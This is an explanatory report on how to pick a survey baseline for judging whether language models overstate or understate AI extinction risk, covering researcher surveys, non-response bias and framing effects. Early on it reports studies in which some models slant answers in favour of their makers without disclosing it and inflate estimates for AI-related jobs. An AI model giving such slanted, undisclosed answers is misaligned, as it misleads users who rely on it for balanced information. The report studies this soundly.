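# Choosing a reference baseline for judging whether models overstate or understate AI risk

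## What it takes to say that a model overstates AI risk

Suppose a language model estimates a 10% chance that AI will destroy or permanently disempower humanity. That is above the median estimate among machine-learning researchers but below the mean, so whether the model overstates or understates the risk depends on which of the two is the baseline.

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from large amounts of text to answer questions in writing. "AI risk" covers many possible harms, but much of the argument is about the worst, in which advanced AI ends human life or takes control of the future from humans. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability of that outcome and got a median answer of 10.0%. The question's wording came from a 2023 survey of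 people who publish at leading AI venues, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The median answer in that survey was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

Whether models overstate or understate AI risk matters because many people now get information from AI assistants, and the companies that make them have a financial interest in what the public believes about AI. Some models favour their makers. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to pop and varied the company in which the user was considering investing. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their maker, than when it was OpenAI, and their answers rarely disclosed this bias. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper,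 2026) had 21 models discuss 206 unflattering news stories about AI companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were less critical of their own makers, though the newest model from each company showed this bias least. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no sign of it. Models may also favour AI in general. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models' salary estimates rose by about 10% when only the title in a job description was changed from an ordinary one to an AI-related one.

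None of these experiments measured answers about extinction, and it isn't obvious which way a maker's interests would bias them. A low estimate might calm regulators, while a high one makes the product sound powerful. Detecting a slant in either direction requires a baseline to compare the answers with.

### Why there is no true value to check against

Insurers can estimate a driver's risk of an accident because they have records of many similar drivers. Statisticians call such a set of cases a reference class, and the frequency of accidents within it a base rate. Extinction caused by AI has no base rate because it has never happened, and the nearest comparisons (the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, accidents with mass deaths) reveal very little about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) start from this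 problem in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They go through the ways a forecaster might justify a figure and find none that works.

Theory can sometimes substitute for records. Nobody has seen a giant asteroid hit the Earth, but astronomers can estimate how often it happens by counting thousands of small impacts and extrapolating from the relation between an asteroid's size and the frequency of impacts. AI risk depends on technical progress and the behaviour of governments and companies, and no one has a comparable model for these. So estimates rely on judgement, and they vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 review of AI risks, lists estimates from well-known figures that range from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety).

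A good record on other questions is little evidence that a forecaster doesn't overstate rare dangers, because ordinary scoring rules barely penalize doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one of them never goes below 1%, and so overstates every truly remote danger, some of them by a factor of thousands. Under the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), they estimate that it would take around a trillion forecasts before the better forecaster was 95% likely to come out ahead. The exact figure depends on their set-up, in which the two forecast different events and luck plays a larger part, but the general point holds. The logarithmic score, another common rule, gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster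 who says 0% and turns out wrong, but almost no penalty to one who says 1% about a one-in-a-million danger.

Answers to the survey question itself can't be scored either. The researcher survey set no deadline, so a "no" never becomes final, and after a "yes" nobody would be able to do the scoring. Even a definite "no" would not show that a 10% estimate was too high, because a world that faced a 10% risk would probably survive.

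Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such numbers. This goes further than the lack of a true value requires. Hickman (2024), from the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stated probabilities still help because they let people track who predicts AI progress well. The Forecasting Research Institute has done some of this tracking. In 2022 it held a tournament on threats to humanity between subject specialists and superforecasters, people selected for a record of accurate forecasts on short-range and mostly geopolitical questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's analysis of 38 questions that had come due, found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. This is a reason to doubt their judgment of how fast the technology moves, but only weak evidence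 about extinction, because someone who correctly predicts next year's test scores can still be wrong about what powerful systems will do to the world. Grace and colleagues warn readers not to treat their own respondents' predictions as a reliable guide to objective truth.

### What fixes a baseline

The claim that a model overstates AI risk is incomplete without a baseline to compare the model's answer with. A baseline is the set of answers that a stated group gave to a stated question on a stated date. An answer overstates the risk relative to a baseline if it is above the figure used to summarize the baseline, and understates it if it is below. Neither term implies that the group is right.

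Anyone who compares a model's answers about AI risk with a baseline has chosen, often without saying so, a population, a question, a date, a kind of answer, and a statistic for combining many answers into one.

Whether a model overstates AI risk can depend on whose estimates it is compared with. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard University event, using a question adapted from the one Grace and colleagues had asked researchers. Before the event, the audience's median answer fell in the range from 40% to 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers. A model that answers 10% is therefore above the researchers' median, but understates the risk about fivefold when measured against the audience. The audience had chosen to come, their question had an added parenthesis with the word "unimpeded", they picked a range where the researchers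 had entered a number, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys, so nobody can say how much of the gap each difference explains.

Even a careful comparison can use answers given years apart. Kauk copied the researchers' question word for word, but the researchers answered in October 2023 and the models in November 2026.

The kind of answer being compared is easier to overlook. Grace and colleagues asked for probabilities, but they also asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved and whether society should give AI safety research more priority. The spread of false information drew the most concern, and most respondents thought safety research should get more priority. A model might give a probability well above the researchers' median and still rank the scenarios exactly as they do. It might also give a tiny probability and consistently call for far more safety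 research, since a reasonable person may think a 1% chance of extinction is enough to act on. Grace and colleagues also point out that people may be concerned about a scenario because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and the ranking doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

### Median, mean and spread

Suppose five people give the probabilities 0%, 1%, 5%, 14% and 60%. The median is the middle answer when they are sorted, here 5%. The mean is the sum divided by the number of people, here 80% divided by 5, or 16%. A model that answers 10% is above the median and below the mean, just as with the real researchers, and for the same reason. Probabilities cannot go below zero, so the low answers are close together, while a few high answers are far above the rest and raise the mean.

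If the most worried person lowers their estimate from 60% to 30%, the median stays at 5% but the mean drops to 10%. The model's unchanged answer then matches the group's mean exactly.

Neither the median nor the mean is the correct statistic. The median is the middle answer, so it doesn't reflect how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. The mean gives every answer equal weight, which suits someone who wants to pool the group's forecasts and doesn't know whom to believe, but a few very high answers can raise it a lot.

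Neither shows the spread of the answers, which run from 0% to 60% in the made-up group. In a large group, a single extreme answer can stretch the full range, so people usually report the range that holds the middle 90% of answers. For the researchers, that range was 0% to 70%. An answer of 10% is well within it, and many researchers gave higher answers, so saying that 10% overstates the risk by the researchers' standards can mean only that it is above their midpoint.

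### Which outcome the number is about

A probability of AI "doom" can refer to different outcomes. The review of AI risks mentioned above found writers using the word for existential catastrophe, for human extinction and for permanent disempowerment.

Extinction is the death of everyone, or nearly everyone. Disempowerment leaves people alive but without control over their future. The researcher survey combined the two by asking about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Philosophers use the term "existential catastrophe", which is hard to define. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers defining it as human extinction but rejects that definition, partly because humanity is bound to go extinct eventually.

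In the forecasting studies, "catastrophe" on its own means the death of more than 10% of people alive within a five-year period, which today would be over 800 million people. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, who ran the 2022 tournament, found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. How pessimistic they look depends on the outcome one picks. The AI specialists' median probability by 2100 was 12% for a catastrophe caused by AI and 3% for extinction caused by AI. A model that answers 10% is below their median for catastrophe and more than three times their median for extinction.

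These outcomes overlap, but they aren't neatly nested. A pandemic that kills a fifth of humanity is a catastrophe but not an extinction. If everyone lived comfortably under AI systems that nobody could overrule, that would count as disempowerment, even with no deaths. The probability of extinction or disempowerment must be at least as high as that of extinction alone, but it could be higher or lower than the probability of a catastrophe, so an estimate of one is a poor substitute for an estimate of the other.

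Smaller harms include deepfakes, unfair hiring software and a widening gap between rich and poor. Several of these are already happening, so it often makes little sense to ask how probable they are, and surveys tend to ask how worried people are instead. A model whose answers are mostly about deepfakes may seem to understate AI risk to a reader who is thinking of extinction, and to overstate it to a reader who thinks the whole subject is overblown.

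### Accuracy, representativeness and fairness

People who say that a model gets AI risk wrong may be making any of three complaints, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

We can't tell how close a model's estimate of AI risk is to the true probability, but we can identify some errors without knowing that probability. For example, a model's estimates are inconsistent if it assigns a higher probability to extinction than to the broader outcome of extinction or disempowerment. It is also an error for a model to report the researchers' median estimate as 50%, because the published figure is different.

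Representativeness is closeness to what some group thinks. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) measured it by comparing the distribution of a model's answers with a population's, averaged over many questions. Since groups disagree, no model can match them all. Matching one group's average isn't enough either, as *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) shows with questions on happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust. On scales that end at 1, its models typically scored about 0.83 for closeness to each demographic group's answers, but only about 0.06 for getting right which groups resemble each other and which differ. The paper calls the first score "accuracy", although it measures agreement with people, not with the facts. Something similar may happen with AI risk, since the models in Kauk's study cluster so tightly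 around 10% that, as he warns, they may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

A model's answer can represent researchers' views and still be wrong. If the true risk were 1%, a model that answered 5% would match the median researcher's estimate but be five times too high.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, call a response neutral if it wins as much approval as possible from people on opposing sides while keeping that approval balanced between them. They note that nobody has argued that matching the distribution of public opinion makes a model neutral. They also limit their test to disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and exclude factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. AI risk involves both. The likelihood of extinction is a factual question, even if nobody can settle it, while how much growth or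 convenience to give up to reduce that likelihood is a question of values. A model could also win balanced approval by setting out both cases without giving a probability, and then there would be no estimate to compare with a median.

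## Surveys that ask machine-learning researchers for a probability

The question Kauk put to 241 models comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research organization AI Impacts runs among people who publish at leading machine-learning venues. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and has published results from the first three. She said the 2024 results were "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, and that they should be out soon in a reply to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), which asked for something more recent than the 2023 round. They had still not appeared by early December 2026, so anyone who wants this baseline has to use answers from October 2023.

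### How the 2023 round worked

In 2022, Grace's team invited a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 738 people replied. For the 2023 survey, the team tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066. About 1,600 of the emails bounced. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

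A low response rate causes non-response bias if the people who answer hold different views from those who don't. To limit this bias, the team paid respondents $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. In an earlier pilot with two groups of about 1,000 researchers each, the group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate than the group offered nothing. The team also described the topic in the invitation as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so people who worry about AI had no special reason to open it.

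The team kept the survey short by giving most questions to a random subset of respondents. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 95% of respondents reached the end. Some critics mistakenly took the small number of answers to the extinction questions to mean that people had skipped them.

### The answers

Almost every respondent got a question about the overall impact of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Respondents had to assume that such machines will exist at some point, and then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the medians and means of 2,704 responses:

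| Outcome for humanity | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as people flourishing far more than today | 10% | 23% |
| Good overall | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad overall | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 9% |

The means add up to 100% because each person's five answers do, but the medians add up to only 75% because, for each outcome, some people gave a probability far above the median.

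Respondents also got one of three versions of a question about extinction or disempowerment. The general version, which Kauk copied, drew 1,321 answers. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The medians for the other two versions were 5% and 10%.

The high mean comes mostly from the upper half of the answers. Half of the respondents answered 5% or less, so together they add at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean. The other half must add at least 13.7 points, so their answers average 27% or more. The top twentieth, who answered 70% or more, add at least 3.5 points, more than the entire lower half.

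People often misread the median of 5%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines about the results as variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity, which makes it sound as if researchers agree. A worse misreading is that "5% of researchers expect extinction", which turns a probability into a share of people. The median means that at least half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, and 47% gave 10% or more. The share who think the outcome more likely than not is a separate figure that happens to be at least 5% too, since one respondent in twenty answered 70% or higher.

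Both versions also omit "disempowerment". Grace admits in the FAQ that nobody can tell how much of their probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and that some wrote in other disasters when given the chance.

### Who gives higher answers

On the extinction questions, researchers who did their undergraduate degree in Asia gave a median answer of 10%, compared with 5% for those who studied in North America or Europe. The median was 9% among respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject and 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little. University and industry researchers didn't differ.

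These gaps are not very reliable. On the overall-impact question, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in every group. So many people answer exactly 5% that a group's median can stay there while opinions shift, then jump when they shift a little further.

Grace and colleagues mention two plausible explanations for the link with prior thought, if the link is real. Thinking about a subject presumably improves people's predictions, and if that explains the link, the 9% should get more weight. But people may also think about AI risk because it already worries them.

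Field (2025) investigated the causes of this disagreement in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and 111 took part. They rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety research and, for comparison, four from ordinary machine learning, on a five-step scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". Of the participants, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the hypothesis that advanced systems will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising systems more capable than people.

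Participants also rated their agreement with nine statements about AI. Those who thought that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn a misbehaving AI off. Those who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to want technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls these two world views AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent". The data show that certain beliefs tend to occur together, but not that researchers fall into two camps.

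People who knew the safety ideas better were more worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Reading the safety literature may make people worry, but people may also read it because they already worry. The sample also included a small number of safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the study. They know the terms and are worried about the risks, so their answers alone could produce part of the correlation.

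Field's own experiment also gives little support to the idea that scepticism comes mainly from ignorance of the arguments. Each participant read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely moved, and the differences between the passages weren't statistically significant, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

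Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, and the response rate of about 10% was lower than ESPAI's. The study also measured agreement with statements, so it doesn't provide a probability to compare with a model's answer. But it gives a reason to expect wide disagreement among researchers, since some picture AI as a piece of software and others as something closer to a new species.

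### Earlier surveys

Some earlier surveys found less concern. Grace and colleagues cite one that Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019 among researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Of the 2,652 people invited, 524 (about 20%) took part. Their median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in every published round of ESPAI, before and after. The response rate was higher than in ESPAI's 2023 round, but that may not explain the lower median, because ESPAI's 2016 round also had a somewhat higher response rate than the 2023 round and its median was 5%.

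In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked researchers in computational linguistics whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 36% agreed. The field looks more sceptical, but the answers don't translate into probabilities, because a researcher who puts the chance at 5% could reasonably call such a catastrophe plausible or implausible. The sample was also small, with 327 replies from a target population of 6,323.

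In a 2023 Generation Lab poll of 216 computer science professors, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end". This is consistent with ESPAI's 2023 round, in which 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Even so, nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%.

### Did worried researchers answer more often?

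ESPAI got no response from 85% of the people it contacted, so its respondents could in principle be mostly those who were worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 50.5% from a self-selected Harvard audience, three times the researchers' mean, which may indicate how far self-selection could shift a result.

Grace's best reply is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions. These respondents are very unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about AI risk. Only 10.3% of all respondents chose the top answer, "a great deal", which the survey described as having a particular interest in the subject.

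This is good evidence that the 5% median doesn't come from enthusiasts, but researchers who have thought hard about AI risk and consider it nonsense may still refuse to take part. Their absence would raise the median of those who had thought a lot, but it wouldn't affect the group that Grace points to. She knows of a few such refusals and thinks there are not many more. In 2024 she gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't taken part. Only twelve people used it, far too few to settle the matter, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

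Grace's reply also has a drawback, because it defends the 5% with answers from people who say they have barely considered the question. The more the median depends on those answers, the less it reflects expertise about AI risk.

The team also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person on the list. Neither gap seems to matter much. Industry and university researchers had the same median on the extinction questions, and 59% of the highly cited researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all participants. Among people with 20 or more years in their field, the share was somewhat lower, at 48%. Researchers in Asia were 84% as likely to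 reply as average, and since those who studied there gave higher probabilities, the lower response rate would tend to lower ESPAI's figures. These comparisons cannot detect sceptics who didn't reply but resemble respondents on the characteristics the team checked.

The vague invitation protects the sample from self-selection only until people open the survey, which mentions human extinction on its third page. Another 492 people opened it and left without answering anything. If all of them left because they found the idea silly, and each would have given an extremely bad outcome less than 5%, the share of people giving it 5% or more would fall from 58% to 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%. Even this pessimistic assumption changes the result very little.

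We have no such reassurance about the roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey. If every non-respondent would have answered 0% to the general extinction question, the median among everyone contacted would be 0% and the mean about 2.4%. That is very implausible, given how similar the respondents' answers were across groups. But confidence in the 5% figure still rests partly on a judgement about how non-respondents would have answered.

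### The organizers and their questions

AI Impacts has received money from funders, such as Open Philanthropy, that support effective altruism. This movement tries to use resources to do the most good, and it has come to treat AI as a threat comparable to nuclear weapons. Scientific American reported that some researchers suspect the movement of influencing the survey.

Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money goes to respondents, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias if the aim were to create it. In 2022 she also tested whether the names on the invitation mattered by sending versions with different logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. The response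 rates were all 8% or 9% before reminders. She concedes that this wasn't a careful experiment, and similar response rates don't show that the same kinds of people replied to each version. The 2016 round is better evidence, because its median was already 5% when, by her account, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were much less well known.

A more serious complaint is about the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading them. He told Scientific American that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any result from such questions could support an alarming conclusion.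 He also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risks carefully, and noted that nobody had asked them to justify their predictions.

Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to the overall-impact question (median 5%, mean 9%) but not to the general extinction question, which asks about "future AI advances" without assuming that machines will surpass people. Someone who thinks machines never will can answer 0%.

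Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part in the survey and later regretted it, raised an objection that does apply there. He said the survey invites speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. Two people who both answer 5% may be thinking of different mechanisms, such as an engineered virus and a slow loss of political control, in which case their agreement means little. A model's answer has the same defect if it comes without an explanation.

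Grace thinks it is important to know whether AI researchers take existential risk seriously, and that at least one survey should ask them. She also denies that the survey dwells only on extinction, since half of the respondents were asked about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction from AI. But the sample is missing at least one prominent sceptic, Dietterich, who refused to take part because of the questions.

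Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticized the survey's choice of venues. The survey leaves out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics, so "AI researchers" here means people who published at six mostly technical venues. She also suspected that more junior researchers would be more likely to reply because they get less email. The citation figures support her suspicion about who replies, but suggest that this made little difference to the answers.

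### How much the guesses are worth

Grace and colleagues accept the objection that their respondents are not trained forecasters. When answers range from 0% to 70%, most must be far from the truth. The researchers' answers also change with the wording of a question, and their past forecasts of AI progress have a mixed record. Grace and colleagues note that the average of many poor guesses can still be good, as it sometimes is when a crowd guesses a quantity. But averaging only cancels errors that go in different directions. Machine-learning researchers read much the same papers and share a professional culture, so they may well make some of the same errors.

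Grace's other defence is that governments have to act on somebody's guesses anyway, and that the guesses of thousands of well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whichever official makes the decision. This is a reasonable argument for consulting researchers, but it doesn't make 5% a measurement of the risk.

Within the limits of its sample, the survey measures opinion in the field, which is enough to catch some errors in what models tell people. A model's answer is wrong if it states that hardly anyone who works on AI takes extinction seriously, or that most AI researchers expect AI to destroy or disempower humanity. The field's opinion also can't be summarized as a single level of alarm. In the survey, 70% of those asked wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, while 55% of another random subset thought that people's concerns about AI risk came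 largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

### Three years later

Researchers' opinions can change fast. In 2016, ESPAI's respondents, in aggregate, gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in October 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. Views about extreme harm changed less. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three rounds, though the mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023. This gives some reason to think the median might still be near 5%, but no one has published a new measurement in the three years of rapid progress since then.

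*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts each chose the three areas of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8% chose the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks, and 23.5% chose the second most common, the centralization of power. So experts disagree about which dangers matter most as well as about how large they are.

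Some evidence also suggests that researchers have become more worried. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 what pace of progress would make researchers most optimistic, 35% chose a slower one and 38% a faster one. The questions differ and the samples may too, so this doesn't establish a trend. But if researchers' estimates of the risk have also risen, a model that answers 10% today may be closer to their current median than to the 2023 figure.

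## How the wording and form of the question change the answers

Researchers' answers depend on what they are asked as well as when. In October 2023, ESPAI respondents gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better than people by 2047. Those asked instead about machines being able to do every job gave an even chance by 2116. The two groups came from the same pool of researchers and answered in the same three weeks.

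A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording, order or answer format when its substance stays the same or nearly the same. Framing effects complicate any judgement about a model, because a gap between the model's answer and a baseline may come entirely from differences between the questions.

### Split samples

In a split-sample design, a survey team randomly assigns half of its respondents to one wording of a question and half to another. Random assignment gives the two halves much the same mix of views, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording must be the cause. Two separate surveys, such as those of the researchers and the Harvard audience, don't allow this inference.

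Two groups' answers can differ by chance, even if the questions are identical. With groups of 1,321 and 661 people, as in one pair from ESPAI, the share giving a particular answer would often differ by two percentage points, but rarely by more than five.

Grace and colleagues showed respondents different versions of questions on many topics, and some of the differences in wording had no effect. When they asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, half of the 2023 respondents saw an extra example about bias in AI systems. The answers were the same with and without the example, so the team pooled them.

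### Tasks or jobs, years or probabilities

Researchers gave dates 69 years apart for two descriptions of what looks like the same achievement. One group of 1,714 estimated that high-level machine intelligence, which requires machines to outdo human workers at every task, would arrive in 2047. Another group of 774 estimated that machines would outdo human workers in every occupation in 2116. Since a job consists of tasks, machines that reach the first milestone should already have reached the second, or be close to it. The gap also appeared in other rounds of the survey, at 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

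Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the two sets of answers. The wording may be responsible, but so may the lead-up to the questions. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about jobs first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. Picturing the hardest job to automate may well make full automation seem remote. The random split shows that the job questions drew much later dates than the task questions, but it can't show which of these differences was responsible.

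A model's prediction of human-level AI in 2060 is therefore 13 years later than the researchers' forecast for one version of the question and 56 years earlier than their forecast for the other.

The second effect comes from the answer format alone. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability to describe how the probability of a milestone rises over time. Half received the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and filled in the number of years. The rest received the years, usually 10, 20 and 50 from now, and filled in the probabilities. Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The two formats should give the same result because both collect points on the same curve. But for machines that can do every task, the average curve reached 50% after 17 years among researchers who filled in years, and after 34 years among those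 who filled in probabilities.

Counted from 2023, the two formats give dates of roughly 2040 and 2057. The published date of 2047 pools these two quite different answers. Perhaps people take the numbers in a question as a hint about what is reasonable, so a question that mentions 50 years makes a distant date seem normal.

Even the longer of the two figures, 34 years, was shorter than the pooled 2022 figure of 37 years, so researchers had moved towards earlier dates whichever format one prefers.

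### Three questions about extinction

ESPAI's questions about extinction or disempowerment differed by only a few words. Each began with "What probability do you put on" and named the same outcome.

| Version | What differed | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances causing" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" | 661 | 10% | 51% |
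| Time limit | the general version plus "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

AI advances could destroy humanity through loss of control of AI systems or in other ways, such as someone using AI to design a virus. A consistent person would therefore consider extinction from loss of control no more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind, yet the median answer to the question about loss of control was twice as high. The same thing happened in 2022, in much smaller groups.

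The doubling of the median exaggerates the difference between the answers to the two questions. At most about 3% of answers to the general question fell between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as the share of respondents giving at least 10% passes one half. That share was only four points higher for loss of control, and chance would produce a gap that large in groups of this size about one time in ten. Researchers may also see loss of control as nearly the whole danger, in which case the two questions should draw almost equal answers. The 2023 figures alone are therefore weak evidence that the wording raised anybody's estimate, though the same pattern in 2022 strengthens the evidence a little.

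These figures also don't show that any particular researcher was inconsistent, because nobody answered more than one version. Someone who gave loss of control 10% might have given AI advances in general 15%, if asked. But researchers were assigned to the versions at random, so if the gap isn't due to chance, some of them would have given a higher number to the narrower question than to the broader one. We can't tell which ones, and many would probably correct themselves if they saw both questions together.

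The inconsistency affects the choice of baseline. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace argues that the narrower questions set a minimum for the general one. Researchers who see a 5% chance within a hundred years must see at least a 5% chance for all time. By the same reasoning, a median of 10% for loss of control implies at least 10% for AI risk in general, but the researchers who got the general question gave 5%. The median for Kauk's models is 10.0%, which is twice the general figure and equal to the loss-of-control figure. Since Kauk used the general question, 5% is the fair comparison, but a small change in the question would have made it 10%.

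The format of the answer probably matters too. When respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, their mean for an "extremely bad" one was 9%, compared with 16.2% on the general extinction question. One would expect the five-way mean to be higher, because that question covers at least as many disasters and assumes that machines will outperform people. A likely reason it is lower is that anyone who gives 70% to the "extremely bad" outcome has only 30% left for the other four, while the general question has no such constraint. The median was 5% in both formats, so the difference must come mostly from the higher answers. A model's estimate of 10% would be above the five-way mean but below the mean on the general question.

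Grace concludes that the median is robustly at least 5% across question variants. That is fair for the variants her team tried, but all of them asked for a percentage.

### Percentages or "1 in X"

A much larger effect appeared in a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament and published in its 2023 report. The 912 participants were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US according to a post the institute wrote with Bridget Williams. When they answered in percent, their median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

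In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people from the same sample ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a tossed coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then estimated the chance of extinction by filling in X in "1-in-X". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, about 750,000 times lower than before, and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, 600,000 times lower.

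When the institute switched the answer format from percentages to odds, it also changed the examples and was asking about the same risks for a second time. No comparison group answered in percentages after seeing the examples, or in odds without them. The experiment therefore shows that the answers were extremely unstable but not why, although people who retell the result often attribute it to the switch to odds.

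Some evidence suggests that the examples influenced the answers. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, who led the research, described a further test in which his team removed the least likely examples from the list. Several participants then chose the lowest probability that remained. They may not have had a number in mind, only a sense that extinction was about as unlikely as anything listed. Karger wasn't sure how to interpret their answers.

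The format may also contribute. People generally perceive a "5% chance" as less risky than "1 in 20", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). If the same risk feels bigger as a fraction, people would need a smaller fraction to convey that extinction is unlikely. Still, this effect is unlikely to explain more than a small part of the 750,000-fold drop.

Both ways of asking seem to affect the answers, so the lower figures are not necessarily closer to people's real beliefs than the percentages. Percentages seem to distort small probabilities, since a person who thinks in whole numbers has no option between 0% and 1%. Some people also apparently regard 15% as a low risk. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. But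 a list that includes lightning and future presidents pushes answers down, and the participants' second answers are no better tested than their first.

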